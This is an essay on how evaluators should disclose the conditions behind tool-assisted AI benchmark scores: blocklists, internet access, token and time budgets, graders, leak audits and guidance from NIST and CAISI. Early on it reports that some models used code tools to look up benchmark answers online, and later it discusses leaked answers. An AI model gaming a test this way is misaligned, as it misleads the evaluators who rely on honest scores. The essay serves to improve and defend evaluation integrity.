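If a model can run code, evaluators should report whether that code could reach the internet, as well as which search tools the model had. Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, reported in 2025 that some models had used their coding tools to look up answers online. Anthropic's blocklist for Mythos Preview covered the search tool and the page reader, so readers also need to know whether the sandbox had its own internet connection.

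CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI staff ran SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software bugs, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The staff discovered the difference only by reading transcripts that the other evaluators had posted.

Evaluators should publish the blocklist itself, because "with a blocklist" can mean very different things. Anthropic blocked 27 patterns for the exam when it tested Opus 4.6 and 42 when it tested Mythos Preview two months later. Zoom marks agents whose developers mention some kind of filtering, but warns that the filtering may have been poor and that unmarked agents may have used filtering too.

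### How much work the model could do

*LiveBrowseComp* shows how far a model's score can move when someone else tests it. For six models, the table compares its scores on Humanity's Last Exam with the developers' own scores for the full exam, as Zoom lists them:

| Model | Developer's score | *LiveBrowseComp*'s score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.0% | 34.7% | −19.3 |
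| GPT-5.4 | 52.1% | 51.9% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.4% | 45.9% | −5.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.2% | 29.0% | −21.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0% | 49.8% | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.2% | 45.9% | −2.3 |

Kimi K2.6 ranks first of the six models on the developers' figures and fifth on the others. One possible reason is that the *LiveBrowseComp* scaffold made models stop and answer after 256,000 tokens or 250 steps, and didn't condense earlier work to free up space. The researchers accept that this may lower scores, but argue that comparisons between models remain fair because all used the same scaffold.

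That is only partly convincing. If one set of limits barely lowers GPT-5.4's score but lowers Kimi K2.6's by up to 19 points, it favours models that work well within those limits. The conditions also weren't quite identical, since some models had Google Scholar and Google Maps as well, and the Kimi models had their own prompt. The budget may not be the main cause of Kimi's lower score. The search service, the grader or the choice of questions could also have lowered it, and the published details aren't enough to tell which did.

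Even a short phrase about the token budget can matter. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, replacing "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in one section.

Time limits have a similar effect, which also depends on how fast the company's servers run the model. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, Anthropic raised the limits to four hours, about four times the previous length, and used a corrected version of the tasks. Mythos Preview's score rose from 82% to 92.1%, and GPT-5.4's rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. Because Anthropic made both changes at once, it's unclear how much the extra time contributed.

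Evaluators should report both the budget a model was given and how much of it the model used. On BrowseComp, Mythos Preview beat Opus 4.6's best single-agent score by only 3.2 points, but it used 226,000 tokens per question compared with Opus 4.6's 1.11 million. Someone paying for those tokens would probably care more about the difference in token use than the difference in score.

Evaluators should also report how many attempts the model had and how they combined the results, because pass@4 can be far higher than the average score. If a model solves a question on 30% of independent attempts, it will solve it at least once in four attempts 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴).

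Parallel agents are a different case, because the system still has to choose one answer to submit. xAI's chart shows "Pass@1" accuracy, which usually means the score from a single attempt, but one attempt by Heavy involves several agents. An illustration in the announcement shows four, though xAI doesn't state how many ran in the test. Evaluators should report that number, since four agents may cost about four times as much as one.

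### Which questions, and who marked them

Comparing scores from different question sets can put models in the wrong order. Zoom lists Kimi K2 Thinking's 44.9% under the text-only questions, where Grok 4 Heavy has 50.7%. Comparing Kimi's score with Heavy's 44.4%, which comes from a different question set, would wrongly put Kimi slightly ahead. Mixing question sets like this is one of Zoom's main complaints about other rankings.

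Evaluators should also state how they count questions that a model never finishes. When Han and colleagues ran Sonar Deep Research on the exam, 121 of the 2,500 questions failed for technical reasons, which left 2,379. An agent that answered 500 questions correctly would score 21.0% on the questions that ran and 20.0% on the full set. That one-point gap is larger than the effect that Han and colleagues estimated leaked answers had on the exam.

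Graders can treat tool-assisted answers differently from closed-book ones. Anthropic found that an older grader, Claude Sonnet 4, sometimes failed to return a usable score, especially after long runs with tools. This lowered scores on two of Anthropic's tests about scientific figures. In a paired run, such a fault would make the tools look less helpful than they were. Anthropic changed the grader and retested its earlier models.

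At least three models have graded Humanity's Last Exam in the tests described here. Han and colleagues used o3-mini, *LiveBrowseComp* used GPT-OSS, and Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6. Publishing the grader's instructions helps outsiders check the marking. The prompt published in *LiveBrowseComp* instructs the grader to answer "yes" or "no", but the accompanying text counts outputs starting with "A" as correct and those starting with "B" as incorrect, so one of the two descriptions is presumably out of date.

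Evaluators who audit for leaks need a rule for scoring the answers they flag. On the exam, Anthropic counted confirmed leaks as wrong, but on BrowseComp it reran the affected questions for Opus 4.6 with the leaked pages blocked. Either rule is defensible, but readers need to know which one was used and how many answers it changed. Anthropic doesn't report that number for Mythos Preview's exam score. On a single run of 2,500 questions, every 25 correct answers re-marked as wrong would lower the score by one percentage point.

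The audit also depends on the instructions the model was given. CAISI found that some of its own instructions were ambiguous, and others banned research that a human professional would reasonably do. It now recommends that prompts state all the rules evaluators intend to enforce, and no others. If a prompt doesn't forbid looking at pages about the exam, marking a model wrong for reading one may still measure its ability better, but it doesn't show that the model broke a rule.

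### What the score is compared with

A closed-book score is most useful when it comes from the same system as the score with tools. Grok 4 Heavy launched without a published closed-book score, so we can't tell how much of the gap between its 44.4% with tools and the single-agent model's closed-book 25.4% came from the tools and how much from the extra agents.

The reasoning settings should match too. In *LiveBrowseComp*'s closed-book runs, MiniMax M2.5 could write at most 8,192 tokens and DeepSeek V4 Pro 16,384, while both had 256,000 tokens in the runs with tools. Some of their gain with tools may therefore come from the higher token limit. Length can matter even without tools. In Anthropic's closed-book BrowseComp run, Mythos Preview scored 24.0% overall, but only 15.1% on the questions where it wrote no more than 5,000 tokens. In some of the longer transcripts, it worked through possible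 answers in detail. The questions may also have differed in difficulty, so the extra writing may not explain the whole gap.

Evaluators who compare models with people should also report who the people were, how long they had, which tools they could use (including AI) and how many people tried each question. In *LiveBrowseComp*, people solved 31% of the questions using only web search, while the models could also run code and had a page reader that summarised what they opened.

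It also matters whether people helped choose the questions. Human screening of *LiveBrowseComp*'s questions removed the ones that people find easiest, which probably lowered the human searchers' score of 31%, even though the screeners were a separate group.

### What official guidance asks for

Public bodies have begun to publish mostly voluntary guidance on such reporting. In January 2026 NIST released a draft of its practices for automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, and took comments until the end of March. The draft covers AI agents as well as language models, and one of its three parts is about analysing and reporting results.

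NAAIMES, an international network for AI measurement whose ten members include the UK, the US, Japan and the EU, builds on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It asks evaluators to keep full logs of what the model and the grader did, and to record the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings. It also asks them to report how much reasoning effort they allowed and how uncertain the results are. To prevent cheating, it suggests turning off internet access for tests that don't need it and using a language model to scan transcripts.

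However, the network puts tests of agents with tools outside the document's scope. It notes that many of the document's practices still apply to them, and refers readers to the NIST draft and other work for details such as scaffold design. It also cites guidance from the UK AI Security Institute on getting a model to show its full ability, and a joint paper by that institute and CAISI on analysing logs. To report a tool-assisted score properly, an evaluator therefore has to combine several documents.

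Two of the network's recommendations would help with the Kimi scores. Evaluators should compare their results with the developer's and investigate large differences, since a company that hosts a model may run it in a way that makes it perform worse. They should also decide whether to compare models under identical settings or find out what each can do at its best. The marking should be the same either way, but finding each model's best may require different prompts and settings.

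The network also warns against tuning a scaffold on the questions used for the final score. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good scaffolds, and luck shifts each score independently with a standard deviation of about one point. The highest of the ten scores will, on average, be about 1.5 points too high. The network therefore recommends that evaluators tune on separate questions and record the settings they tried and rejected.

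CAISI is more specific about tools, suggesting that test makers document whether a model should have internet access and which rules the model's prompt should contain. It runs its own coding tests fully offline, and in its cybersecurity tests it allows only software installation and access to an approved list of sites. A similar specification for Humanity's Last Exam would be useful because developers currently choose their own blocklists and budgets. Its organisers could define one standard set of tool conditions, and developers could still publish a second score using their preferred set-up.

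### What disclosure costs

Most of the items in the list take almost no effort to report, because the evaluator already knows them. The closed-book run, the leak audit, repeated attempts and any human comparison are expensive. NAAIMES leaves open which practices evaluators with little money should put first. For a tool-assisted score, the closed-book run is probably the best choice, because description can't replace it.

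Blocklists can remove legitimate sources. Anthropic's list for Mythos Preview includes the whole of Qiita, a Japanese site where programmers share technical notes. It also includes "hf.co", Hugging Face's short address. The filter looks for that text anywhere in an address, so it also blocks any ".com" site whose name ends in "hf". Publishing the list lets outsiders notice such mistakes. Readers can also use it to find discussions of the exam, but those pages are already public, so the tradeoff seems reasonable.

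Nobody can repeat a live search exactly, because pages and rankings change. This makes it harder to meet the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which, as NAAIMES notes, requires model evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility. Evaluators can save every page the agent opened so that others can check what it read. But a different agent would open different pages, so the saved pages can't replace the web in a new test. A fixed document collection can, but it is less realistic than the live web.

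Transcripts are the hardest to share, because they contain the questions and often the answers. Han and colleagues recommend releasing full transcripts for open-source agents and summaries for commercial ones. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative part of the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, transcripts for 100 questions would expose 4% of the test and let outsiders see how the agent searched. The evaluator could then leave those questions out of future scores. For private questions, letting a few outside reviewers read the transcripts under an agreement not to share them would be safer.

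### A model statement

A complete statement can be short. This one describes an invented model:

> With tools, Example-1 scored 52.4% on all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam (average of three attempts; 95% confidence interval 50.5% to 54.3%). It scored 44.1% closed-book with the same reasoning setting and token limit. We ran both tests from October 5 to 9, 2026, and did not test people. In the test with tools, a single agent could search the web through Provider A, open pages and run Python in a sandbox without internet access. It could use up to 1 million tokens and 200 steps per question, and used 180,000 tokens on average. Appendix A lists the sites we blocked. Model B graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 196 of 200. Model C read every transcript, and we confirmed 15 leaked answers in 7,500 attempts. We marked these wrong, which lowered the score by 0.2 points. We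 also counted unfinished attempts as wrong.

Many readers will see only a table of scores. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, for example, labels the exam results "with tools", and the details of the method are in a separate system card. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that test results increasingly inform regulatory compliance and insurance decisions, so some of these readers won't be specialists. Evaluators can fit the most important conditions in a single line of a table, for example "52.4% with search and code, 44.1% without; 2,500 questions, one agent, 1 million tokens, October 2026".
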